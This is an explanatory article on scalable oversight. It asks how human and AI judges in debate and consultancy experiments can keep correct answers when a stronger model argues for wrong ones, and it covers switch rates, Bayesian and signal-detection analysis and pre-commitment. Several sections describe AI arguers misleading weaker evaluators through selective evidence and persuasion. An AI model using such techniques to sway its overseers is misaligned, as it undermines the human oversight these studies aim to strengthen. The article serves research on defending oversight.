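# How judges can avoid being argued out of correct answers

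## What does it mean to be argued out of a correct answer?

In research on the oversight of AI systems, a judge is a person or an AI model that decides which answer to a question is right after hearing arguments from others. Judges usually have a view before the arguments begin, and it is often correct. Being argued out of a correct answer means that a judge who would have answered correctly without help adopts a wrong answer after reading a persuasive case for it. Arguments also help judges who began with the wrong answer to correct it, so a remedy that makes judges ignore all arguments would prevent those corrections too.

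Language models now do much of the work of judging other models' outputs in benchmarks and standing in for human raters during training. They change their verdicts easily. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of nine models, verdicts flipped 25–71% of the time under scripted pushback and 62–91% of the time against a model that adapted its arguments. A flip can also correct a mistake, so to measure the harm arguments do, we have to know which verdicts were right at first and count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right.

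### Why the judge is the weaker party

Much of a modern language model's training relies on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. This works only if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, point out that a model with more knowledge than its evaluator can mislead through subtle errors or selective evidence, and that evaluators will find these harder to catch as models improve. Researchers call the general problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor "scalable oversight". A supervisor who could reliably work out the answer alone would not need the system's arguments, so the problem always involves a comparatively weak judge.

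Experimenters reproduce the gap on a small scale by having a strong model argue and non-experts or weaker models judge. They choose questions whose answers they already know so that they can check the judges' decisions afterward.

Many of these experiments use debate, consultancy, or a comparison of the two. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In a consultancy, one AI system argues for an assigned answer, and the judge can ask it questions. Experimenters usually assign the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is the baseline, and it resembles the everyday situation of taking advice from one AI system with nobody there to point out the flaws.

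### Four outcomes and how they add up

The judge's prior answer is the answer it gives, or would give, before hearing any argument. Comparing it with the judge's final answer gives four possible outcomes.

| | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Prior answer correct** | Correct answer kept | Harmful switch |
| **Prior answer wrong** | Helpful switch | Wrong answer kept |

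A judge is argued out of a correct answer when an argument persuades it to switch to a wrong one. This is a harmful switch, while a switch from a wrong answer to the correct one is helpful. Every switch on a two-option question is one or the other. When there are more options, a judge can also switch between wrong answers, which doesn't change its accuracy.

Three quantities determine whether the arguments helped overall. Let *a* be the judge's prior accuracy, the share of questions it would get right without arguments. Let *h* be the harmful switch rate, the share of its correct prior answers that it gives up. Let *g* be the helpful switch rate, the share of its wrong prior answers that it corrects. Final accuracy is then a·(1 − h) + (1 − a)·g, and subtracting *a* gives

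**change in accuracy = (1 − a)·g − a·h**

On 100 questions, a judge with a = 0.8, h = 0.2 and g = 0.5 starts with 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. It then loses 16 of the correct answers and fixes 10 of the wrong ones, finishing with 74 correct, six fewer than if it had heard no arguments. Although the judge accepts half of the corrections and only a fifth of the errors, it still loses accuracy because it started with four times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

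The two terms cancel when a = g / (g + h), which is about 71% in the example. With these switch rates, a judge that starts below 71% gains from the arguments and a judge that starts above it loses. The switch rates alone therefore don't show whether a procedure is good for a judge.

Research on models that revise their own work makes the same split. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separates the probability that a model keeps a right answer on revision (1 − *h*) from the probability that it corrects a wrong one (*g*). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the split to many rounds of revision and treats both rates as constant. Under that assumption, accuracy moves toward *g* / (*g* + *h*) wherever it began, so the judge in the example would fall from 80% to 74%, then to about 72%, and settle near 71%. But a model revising its own answer faces no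 opponent. An arguer who learns from each failed attempt could raise *h* from one round to the next, and accuracy would then fall further.

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) tested whether model judges would revise their verdicts when challenged, counting a verdict as correct if it matched human preferences. The judges corrected 54% of their wrong verdicts and abandoned 45% of their right ones. But because 68% of the verdicts were right to begin with, 64% of the switches were harmful. Every 100 verdicts produced roughly 31 harmful switches and 17 helpful ones. The test was harsh, since every challenge opposed the judge's verdict. Agreement with human preferences fell by 19.8 percentage points when the challenger claimed authority, but by at most 3.3 points in a counterbalanced version.

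### Two ways to measure a prior answer

To tell whether a judge was argued out of a correct answer, we need to know the judge's answer before hearing the arguments. One way to find out is to give the same questions to a separate group that hears no arguments. If judges are assigned to the groups at random, the accuracy of the group without arguments estimates what the others would have scored on their own.

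In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used this design with money at stake. People earned a reward for accuracy on a quiz of ten two-choice questions about trivia, common illusions and future events. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted in real time with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to push the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

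| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Quiz alone | 70.2% |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| Human argued for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Human argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% |

A warning and a cash incentive were evidently not enough to protect people from a model arguing for wrong answers. In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, and a partly different set of questions, people scored 75.3% alone, 83.6% when the model argued for right answers and 57.8% when it argued for wrong ones.

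A comparison of groups shows only the net change, not which quiz takers changed their minds or whether a few arrived at the right answer while Claude was arguing against it. Still, for accuracy to fall from 70.2% to 55.1%, people must have given up at least 15 of every 70 correct answers, a harmful switch rate of 21% or more. Averaging can hide this effect. Accuracy was 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for a wrong one. Claude did each about equally often, so the average was just under 69%, barely below the score of people who worked alone. Someone who saw only that figure would conclude that Claude had hardly any influence.

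The alternative is to ask the same judge before and after the arguments. This shows every switch, so *h* and *g* can be calculated directly from the counts. Rahman and colleagues did this with 68 people who assessed factual claims about COVID-19, half of whom held mainstream views on the disease and half skeptical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy.

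The consultancy sessions measure the problem directly. In 140 of them, the judge began with the correct answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges kept the correct answer 49.3% of the time. In 83 other sessions, the judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the correct one, and 74.7% of judges switched to the correct answer. Consultants were clearly more persuasive when they argued for the truth, but accuracy across these 223 sessions still fell from 62.8% to 58.7% because more judges had started out right than wrong.

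Asking twice has two drawbacks. First, people who are unsure may change their answer the second time regardless of what they read in between. When the consultant argued *for* a judge's correct answer, about 10% of judges dropped it anyway, so the opposing argument does not cause all the switches in a before-and-after experiment. Second, stating an answer first may make judges more attached to it. Recording a prior answer is one of the defenses a judge can use, and an experimenter who asks for one has already applied that defense, perhaps unintentionally. The harmful switch rate among judges who never commit to an answer could therefore be higher than these experiments suggest.

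### How often judges lose correct answers

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people and models with the same before-and-after procedure. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, including controlled nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. The false statement is that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flight was not viable.

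Claude Opus 4.5, also from Anthropic, played every debater and every consultant. In a debate, two copies of the model each wrote three turns of at most 100 words, without seeing the other's turn for that round. In a consultancy, a single copy, which had been told never to concede, argued for three rounds and answered the judge's questions. Each judge chose a statement, gave a confidence score, went through the exchange, and chose again.

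The human judges were non-experts recruited online, and each took part in one session. The researchers roughly balanced the number of judges with correct and mistaken general beliefs about the topic, so that accuracy could rise or fall. After a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within what chance could produce, although the judges became more confident.

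Carro and colleagues also gave some model judges a belief to hold. The model results below come from the other runs, in which each model answered for itself. The last two columns are calculated from the number of switches in each direction.

| Judge | Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct answers lost (*h*) | Wrong answers fixed (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 11% (4 of 38) | 35% (19 of 54) |
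| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 44% (18 of 41) | 41% (16 of 39) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 10% (17 of 162) | 18% (5 of 28) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 14% (22 of 162) | 23% (7 of 30) |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 1% (2 of 168) | 43% (13 of 30) |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.8% | 6% (11 of 171) | 30% (8 of 27) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0% (0 of 184) | 43% (6 of 14) |
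| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 6% (11 of 180) | 63% (10 of 16) |

Human judges corrected wrong answers at least as often in consultancy as in debate, but they abandoned 44% of their correct answers in consultancy and 11% in debate. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19. Their published figures imply that these judges corrected a little over 40% of their wrong answers under either procedure, but abandoned about 36% of their correct ones in consultancy and 13% in debate. Judges with skeptical views showed no significant difference between the procedures. In these two experiments, the benefit of having an opponent was mostly that people kept their correct answers.

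Claude Sonnet 4 gave up about one in ten of its correct answers in debate, practically the same rate as the human judges, but its accuracy fell while theirs rose. This is partly because it fixed fewer of its wrong answers, and partly because it started out right 85% of the time and had little to gain, while people started with more wrong answers than right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 10 of its 16 wrong answers, the best rate in the table, but still finished one answer down because it lost 11 of its 180 correct ones. GPT-5.2 improved mainly by keeping all but two of its correct answers.

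The human debate judges gained 16 points, but they started below the 50% accuracy that coin tosses would have given them, so it would be a mistake to expect the same gain from well-informed judges. At the rates at which these judges switched answers, the break-even point is a prior accuracy of about 77%, so people who started at 80% would end up slightly less accurate. Their rates might differ, though, since people who know more may also be harder to mislead.

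The smaller open models did worse. Google's Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate, slightly worse than guessing. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8% and Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, though neither decline was statistically significant. Gemma's score depended a lot on the order of the arguments. It scored 27.3% when the argument for the true statement came second and 67.7% when it came first, which was still below its score before the debate.

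The samples are modest, and several of the differences are uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4's fall under consultancy was statistically significant, but its fall under debate narrowly missed significance. Chance could explain the gap between the two human groups' final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, but the difference in harmful switches is much harder to attribute to chance. The authors wrote the statements themselves and had no domain experts check them. They also didn't ask any group the same question twice with nothing in between, so the share of switches that would have happened anyway is unknown. People who are guessing will tend to move from 41% toward 50% on a second try, but guessing would not take them past 50%, and it would produce more than four harmful switches among 38 correct answers.

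### What the judge can do

If a judge never changes its answers, the harmful switch rate *h* is zero, but so is the helpful switch rate *g*, and the judge gains no accuracy from hearing the arguments. A useful defense prevents more harmful switches than helpful ones. By the formula, for a judge with 80% prior accuracy, lowering *h* by one percentage point offsets a drop of four percentage points in *g*.

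Four kinds of defense are open to the judge itself:

- **Answering first.** The judge records its prior answer before it sees any argument or advice.
- **Weighing arguments against confidence.** The judge switches only when the case against its answer seems strong enough to outweigh how sure it was.
- **Instruction or training to resist.** Someone warns the judge about misleading arguments, or trains it to hold a correct answer under pressure.
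- **Demanding checkable evidence.** The judge refuses to switch until it has a claim whose truth it can test without trusting the arguer, such as a verified quotation or a failing test case.

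## When should a judge keep its answer?

A judge should keep its answer unless what it hears is strong enough to outweigh how sure it was. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the judge's prior answer has probability *p* of being right. The odds in its favor are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a judge that is 90% sure has odds of 9 to 1. An arguer then makes a convincing case for the other answer. What matters is how much more often the judge would meet such a case if the other answer were true than if it were false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, *L*, and Bayes' theorem gives

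**new odds that the prior answer is right = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ L**

The judge should switch when these odds fall below 1, which happens when *L* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). This rule treats a harmful switch and a missed correction as equally bad. If a harmful switch is three times as bad, *L* has to exceed 3*p*/(1 − *p*).

### A worked example

Suppose a judge is 90% sure of its answer, and an arguer makes a convincing case for a different one. If the arguer can build such a case 80% of the time for a true answer and 60% of the time for a false one, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. The judge's odds fall from 9:1 to 6.75:1, which leaves it about 87% sure, so it should keep its answer.

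A judge can be right to keep its answer even when it finds the opposing case convincing. Over 1,000 such questions, the judge starts with 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If the arguer always opposes the judge, it builds a convincing case against 540 of the right answers and 80 of the wrong ones. A judge that switched every time it was convinced would finish with 440 correct answers instead of 900.

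Now suppose the arguer must produce evidence that the judge can check, and that it can find evidence that passes 80% of the time if its answer is true and 5% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 16, which is above 9. The arguer finds such evidence against 80 of the judge's wrong answers and 45 of its right ones, so an answer backed by this evidence is 64% likely to be true. If the judge switches whenever the evidence passes, it finishes with 935 correct answers. When the arguer can't produce such evidence, the judge's original answer is about 98% likely to be right.

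With a likelihood ratio of 1.33, a judge is justified in switching only if it is less than 57% sure of its answer, while with a ratio of 16 it can be up to 94% sure. The accounting formula gives the same break-even points because, for a judge that switches on every such case, *L* is the helpful switch rate divided by the harmful one.

The number of attempts matters too. If the arguer makes three independent attempts at finding evidence and shows the judge only a successful one, its chance of finding evidence for a false answer rises from 5% to 14%. The likelihood ratio drops to about 7, so the judge should keep its answer after all.

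### When the judge's confidence is wrong

The rule depends on the judge's real chance of being right, but a judge has only its own estimate. If the judge in the example is 99% sure but right only 90% of the time, it will switch only when the likelihood ratio is above 99. It will therefore reject the checked evidence and miss the 35 extra correct answers. An underconfident judge does far worse in this example. If it is only 55% sure, a ratio of 1.33 is enough to change its answer, and its total falls to 440 correct answers.

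A judge can also be overconfident about its ability to spot bad arguments. If it believes that false answers yield a convincing case only 5% of the time, when the true figure is 60%, it will give a convincing case a likelihood ratio of 16 and switch its answer. This kind of overconfidence makes a judge too easy to persuade, while overconfidence about the answer makes it too stubborn. A language model could have both problems. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that models given further training after their initial training on text generally produced more extreme odds, in response to both a stated base rate and the texts they judged.

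### Switching threshold and discrimination

A defense can make a judge harder to persuade, or it can make the judge better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures these two effects separately. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory's basic model, in which an observer responds whenever the evidence exceeds some threshold. For a judge, the evidence is how strong the case against its answer seems, and the response is to change that answer. Cases for true answers seem stronger on average than cases for false ones, but some cases for false answers seem stronger than some for true ones.

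Discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The switching threshold, *c*, is the judge's cutoff, measured from the midpoint between those averages. If *g* is the helpful switch rate and *h* the harmful one,

**d′ = z(g) − z(h)** and **c = −½ [z(g) + z(h)]**

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, *z* is 0 for 50% and about −0.84 for 20%.

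The example judge in the previous section has a *d′* of 0.84. The table shows what happens if either quantity changes, assuming both groups of arguments follow normal curves with the same spread.

| Judge, starting at 80% accuracy | Harmful switch rate | Helpful switch rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 20% | 50% | 74.0% |
| Higher threshold | 5% | 21% | 80.2% |
| Best possible threshold | 2% | 11% | 80.7% |
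| Original threshold, *d′* raised to 2 | 8% | 72% | 88.2% |

A higher threshold for changing its answer stops the losses, but even the best threshold gains this judge less than a percentage point over ignoring every argument, while getting better at telling good arguments from bad ones adds eight points.

The best threshold is the point where an argument's likelihood ratio equals the prior odds, as in the Bayesian rule. In this model, that point is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*d′*, where *d′* measures how well the judge can tell true arguments from false ones. Halving *d′* doubles the threshold, so a judge that can barely tell them apart should almost never switch its answer.

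By the same formulas, the switch rates of the human judges Carro and colleagues tested imply a *d′* of about 0.9 in debate and roughly zero in consultancy. If adding an opponent had only made people more cautious, they would have made fewer harmful switches but also corrected only about a tenth of their wrong answers. In debates, they corrected 35%. The samples were small, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that hearing both sides improved discrimination.

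Instructions to language models seem mainly to move the threshold. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation). They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. After allowing for the other factors, the kind of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in the threshold for refusing and 8% of the variation in discrimination, or how well the models told unsafe requests from safe ones. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. However, refusing requests is a different task from resisting arguments, and the three proprietary models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

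Dong and colleagues found a similar split when they asked open models whether using a given tool would improve a situation. They could make a model more likely to say yes, either by altering its internal activations or by training it to imitate its own altered copy, without significantly changing its discrimination. Training on the correct answers improved discrimination but also moved the threshold for saying yes. Making models more likely to say yes improved accuracy for those that had said it too rarely and reduced accuracy for those that had said it too often. Likewise, a defense that made a judge firmer would reduce its accuracy if the judge already changed its answers too rarely.

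Researchers disagree about whether inoculation against misinformation helps people tell true news from false. Inoculation teaches people common tricks in advance, for instance through an online game called Bad News. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes two analyses that found people more skeptical afterward but no better at telling true news from false. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a preregistered study with Indian headlines, also found no improvement in this ability. But *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, found an improvement, with no increase in general skepticism, across 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Stafford notes that the experiments came from proponents of inoculation.

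The choice of test items can hide the difference between better judgment and general skepticism. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* points out that if the false items look believable at first and the true ones already look doubtful, extra skepticism alone can look like a benefit. Likewise, if the arguer in a test of judges always defends the wrong answer, a judge that has only become more stubborn will seem to have become better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

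### Ignoring persuasive arguments

A judge with no ability to tell good arguments from bad ones should ignore arguments entirely. The blogger Scott Alexander defends doing this on certain subjects in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he first published in 2013. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which also seemed obviously correct, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other fringe historians, whose theories were just as convincing but contradicted one another, so some of them had to be false. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and would side with the professors however good the case against them sounded.

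Alexander in effect estimated that false theories come with a convincing case about as often as true ones do. If he is right, the likelihood ratio of a convincing case is 1, and sticking with one's prior is, as he puts it, "the correct Bayesian action".

In Carro and colleagues' consultancy sessions, the ratio was close to 1. People gave up right answers about as often as wrong ones, so a change of mind was no sign that the person had been wrong. Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 judges did a little better when a consultant argued against them. Their ratio was roughly 1.5, which justifies switching only when a judge is less than about 60% confident. They had started out right slightly more often than that, so being persuaded was some evidence that they were wrong, but not enough to justify switching.

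Alexander says that he would not admit even the slightest possibility that the arguer is right, which goes further than the mathematics supports. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a judge that was 90% sure of its answer still 90% sure, with a 10% chance that it is wrong. How well the policy works also depends on how good the judge's prior is. Alexander took his from professional archaeologists, but he points out that in some circles the claim that astrology *doesn't* work sounds weird. Someone raised in those circles who adopted his policy would go on believing in astrology.

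He accepts limits of this kind. He trusts his own reasoning in most matters and reserves the policy for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also thinks that only people who never learn to ignore arguments can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong. His argument is about how convincing a case sounds, so it gives a judge no reason to ignore evidence it can check.

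### The dogmatism paradox

Alexander ignores some arguments because he doubts his ability to judge them. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a puzzle about people in the opposite position, who know the answer and want to keep it. He lectured on it in 1972, and Gilbert Harman put a version into print the following year, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* recounts. Harman's version runs roughly as follows:

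1. I know that some statement is true.
2. Evidence against a true statement is misleading.
3. So I know that any evidence against this statement is misleading.
4. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
5. So I can disregard any future evidence against the statement.

Each step looks plausible, yet the conclusion allows anyone who knows something to ignore all evidence against it. Harman replied that new evidence can make us lose the knowledge the argument starts from. Suppose I know my car is in the parking lot, and then my reliable colleague Doug tells me he saw a car just like it being towed. I no longer know that the car is there, so I no longer know that Doug's report is misleading.

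Only complete certainty would justify a judge in dismissing all evidence against its answer in advance. Before seeing such evidence, a judge that is 90% sure of its answer is also 90% sure that the evidence would mislead, but that probability changes once the evidence arrives. In the worked example, the judge was right on 900 of 1,000 questions, but on only 45 of the 125 where the arguer's evidence passed the check. If it dismissed the evidence in those 125 cases, it would be wrong 64% of the time.

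Kripke replied that Harman had missed the point, which was about a resolution made in advance. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes his reasoning. If I know that an action will lead to something I want above all to avoid, I should resolve now not to take it. Letting contrary evidence sway me would make me lose a true belief, so I should resolve not to be swayed. Someone who keeps this resolution by avoiding Doug altogether never gets the report that would have destroyed their knowledge.

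Maria Lasonen-Aarnio raises another objection to Harman. Some evidence is too weak to destroy knowledge, and his reply does not explain why I should give such evidence any weight. Simpson's *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone* (2024) answers both objections by rejecting step 3. His example is Elena, who knows from her teacher that there is an exam tomorrow. If a reliable friend told her that the exam was off, she would believe the friend. So although she knows about the exam, she does not know that any evidence against it would be misleading. This fits a judge that reasons in probabilities. Weak evidence can lower its confidence from 90% to 87% without changing its answer.

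Refusing to listen also faces a general objection. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that gathering evidence maximizes expected value when doing so takes negligible resources. Bob Beddor has argued that even planning to avoid counterevidence is therefore irrational. But Good's proof assumes a reasoner who weighs the evidence correctly. The judge that switched on every convincing case went from 900 correct answers to 440 and would have done better hearing nothing. Kripke later granted that "sometimes the dogmatic strategy is a rational one". A judge that distrusts its reactions in the moment can still decide beforehand what kind of evidence would change its answer, rather than shut out everything.

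### Fixing the rule in advance

The economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, worked out how to choose such a rule. In their model, a speaker wants a listener to accept a request, whether or not it deserves acceptance. Whether it deserves acceptance depends on two facts. The speaker knows both, but the listener can check only one. The speaker can lie without penalty. Before the speaker talks, the listener settles on a rule for which fact to check and what result to accept. In one of their examples, an employer has time to interview only one of an applicant's two previous employers.

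In one of their examples, each of the two facts has a value from 1 to 5, and all 25 combinations are equally likely. In the hiring story, these values would be the applicant's scores in two past jobs. The employer wants to hire only if the scores add up to at least 7, which is true of 10 combinations. Suppose the employer hires anyone who can show one score at or above a cutoff. Counting the combinations gives the following results.

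| Score the applicant must show | Wrongly hired | Wrongly turned away | Mistakes out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 3 or more | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 4 or more | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Nobody is hired | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Hiring the applicant is like a judge switching its answer, and rejecting the applicant is like keeping its prior answer. A judge that never switched would be right 60% of the time. One that accepted any verified score consistent with a total of 7 would be right only 44% of the time, even though every score it saw was genuine. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the best rule is to accept only a 5, which makes the listener right 80% of the time.

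The rule rejects a 4 because the applicant chose which job to show. If the employer picks one of the jobs and finds a 4, the applicant is suitable in three cases out of five. If the applicant picks, a 4 means there was no 5 to show, and the applicant is suitable in only three of the seven remaining combinations. The same true fact is weaker evidence when an interested party selects it. When an arguer gives a judge an accurate quotation, the judge should therefore ask how easily someone defending a false answer could have found one just as good.

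Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule makes fewer than five mistakes by comparing applicants in groups of three. One group has a suitable applicant with scores of 4 and 3, and two unsuitable applicants who can claim the same scores. The unsuitable applicant with 4 and 1 will pass if the employer checks the first job, and the one with 2 and 3 will pass if the employer checks the second. Any rule must therefore turn away the suitable applicant or let one of the others through, so the chances of a mistake across the three add up to at least 1. The 25 combinations contain five separate groups like this, so the total is at least five.

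Sometimes the best rule involves chance. In another of their examples, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. Neither testimony alone is much evidence of a contradiction. The judge's best rule is to have the lawyer state what both witnesses will report, then check one of them at random. With three possible testimonies per witness, this rule makes an average of 1.5 mistakes over the nine combinations, compared with 2 for the best rule without a random choice.

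A rule chosen in advance is of little use if the listener drops it as soon as the speaker starts talking. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that there is always an optimal rule the listener has no reason to drop, because speakers can respond to it in a way that makes following it the listener's best choice even after hearing the claim. For example, an employer tempted to make an exception for an applicant showing a 4 would find that the applicant is more likely to be unsuitable than suitable.

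## Does answering first protect human judges?

Answering first helps people resist a group that is plainly wrong, but the evidence that it helps against wrong advice from an AI is much weaker. In the most detailed experiment, when an AI's advice was wrong, people who answered first and then learned that the AI disagreed did worse than people who saw its advice from the start. In three other experiments, from research on overseeing AI systems, every judge answered first, so the results can't show whether doing so helped.

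Experiments also differ in what the judge hears. Bare advice is an answer without reasons. An explanation includes reasons but may not respond to the judge, while a sustained argument continues over several turns and can address the judge's objections. A defense that works against bare advice may fail against an argument.

### How it could help and how it could backfire

A judge who must answer first has to think about the question alone. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people rarely analyze each piece of AI advice and instead follow a general rule about whether to trust the system. Someone who has already worked out an answer can compare the advice with it and, if the two differ, may want to know why.

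Answering first also keeps the advice from acting as an anchor, a starting point that pulls later judgments toward it. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw an AI's recommendation only after deciding for themselves. People also like to be consistent, so they may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given.

Independent thought could help judges tell when to change their answers, because they understand the question better by the time they weigh the opposing argument. A wish for consistency would only make them less willing to switch, which protects wrong answers as well as right ones. If a judge and an adviser make the same mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation, and the judge has no reason to look again.

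### Resisting a group that is always wrong

The classic test comes from Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, which adapted a procedure by the psychologist Solomon Asch. They asked 101 students at New York University which of three lines matched a given line in length. The right answer was easy to see, but three other people, who seemed to be fellow subjects, all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of every 18 judgments. Students judged one series of 18 with the lines in view and another from memory, so each had 24 chances to go along with a mistake.

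In the face-to-face version, the three others were accomplices sitting in the room. In the anonymous version, partitions separated the students, who answered by pressing buttons. Panel lights seemed to show the others' choices, but an accomplice controlled the lights. Deutsch and Gerard also varied whether students wrote down their own judgment before learning the others' answers. The table gives the average number of times a student repeated the group's mistake.

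| What the student did first | Face to face | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote on an erasable pad and wiped it after each judgment | not tested | 3.90 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet that nobody would collect | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |

Students who wrote nothing down went along with the group about 30% of the time face to face and 25% of the time anonymously. Writing an answer first, on an unsigned sheet, cut both figures to 7% or less. Signing the sheet and handing it in did not lower them further.

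The erasable pad was less effective. Students who used it knew that nobody else would see what they had written, and they still made 3.90 errors on average. Deutsch and Gerard guess that students with a sheet of paper felt that others could see their answers, even though nobody was going to collect them, and that the pad removed this feeling. The pad still made the first judgment less tentative and stopped students from misremembering what they had thought before the others answered. If they are right, more than half of the sheet's benefit came from feeling that others might see the answers.

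The experiment could only show the benefits of answering first, because the group was never right when a student was likely to be wrong. Asch's subjects averaged less than one error when they judged the lines alone, so someone who ignored everybody else would have scored almost perfectly. Writing an answer down clearly reduced harmful switches, but there were almost no helpful switches for it to prevent.

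The others also gave no reasons for their answers, and part of their influence was social. Deutsch and Gerard told one set of anonymous students that the most accurate groups would win theater tickets. These students wrote nothing down and made 12.47 errors on average, about twice as many as anonymous students with no group prize. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling an obligation to the group. An AI adviser probably creates less of that feeling, so a commitment that works by countering social pressure may protect judges less against an AI.

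### Advice that is usually right

An AI system's advice is often better than the judge's own answer, so resisting it can make the judge's answers worse. Buçinca and colleagues measured both the benefit and the harm of resisting advice with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. It explained its suggested replacements with estimates of how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste.

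In the simpler designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. In the three "cognitive forcing" designs, they either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
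|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions the AI got right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of right answers from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI got 49% right. When the AI was right, the forcing designs appear to have lowered that share by about five percentage points. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this loss offset most of the gain, and overall accuracy was practically the same.

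We can't tell from these results how much answering first contributed. Buçinca and colleagues grouped it with the other two forcing designs in their analysis and found no significant differences among the three. A short wait may work as well as a recorded answer. People who enjoy demanding mental work also benefited more than others.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied veterinary radiologists to see whether order matters in clinical imaging. Later researchers cite both studies for the idea that people may weigh advice differently depending on when they receive it.

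In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of AI advice in three experiments. People living in Germany looked at pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same man. The AI's advice was only "match" or "mismatch", and it was right 92.5% of the time. Participants knew that it could be wrong, but not how often.

The first experiment compared showing AI advice immediately with showing it only on request. Its 80 participants requested advice on only 27% of trials when they had the choice, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. People did slightly better with immediate advice when the AI was right and somewhat better with advice on request when it was wrong, though chance could explain the second difference. People who requested advice and got a wrong answer did no better than people who saw the wrong answer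 automatically. Kokje and colleagues infer that people ask when they are unsure, and that unsure people tend to go along with the answer they get.

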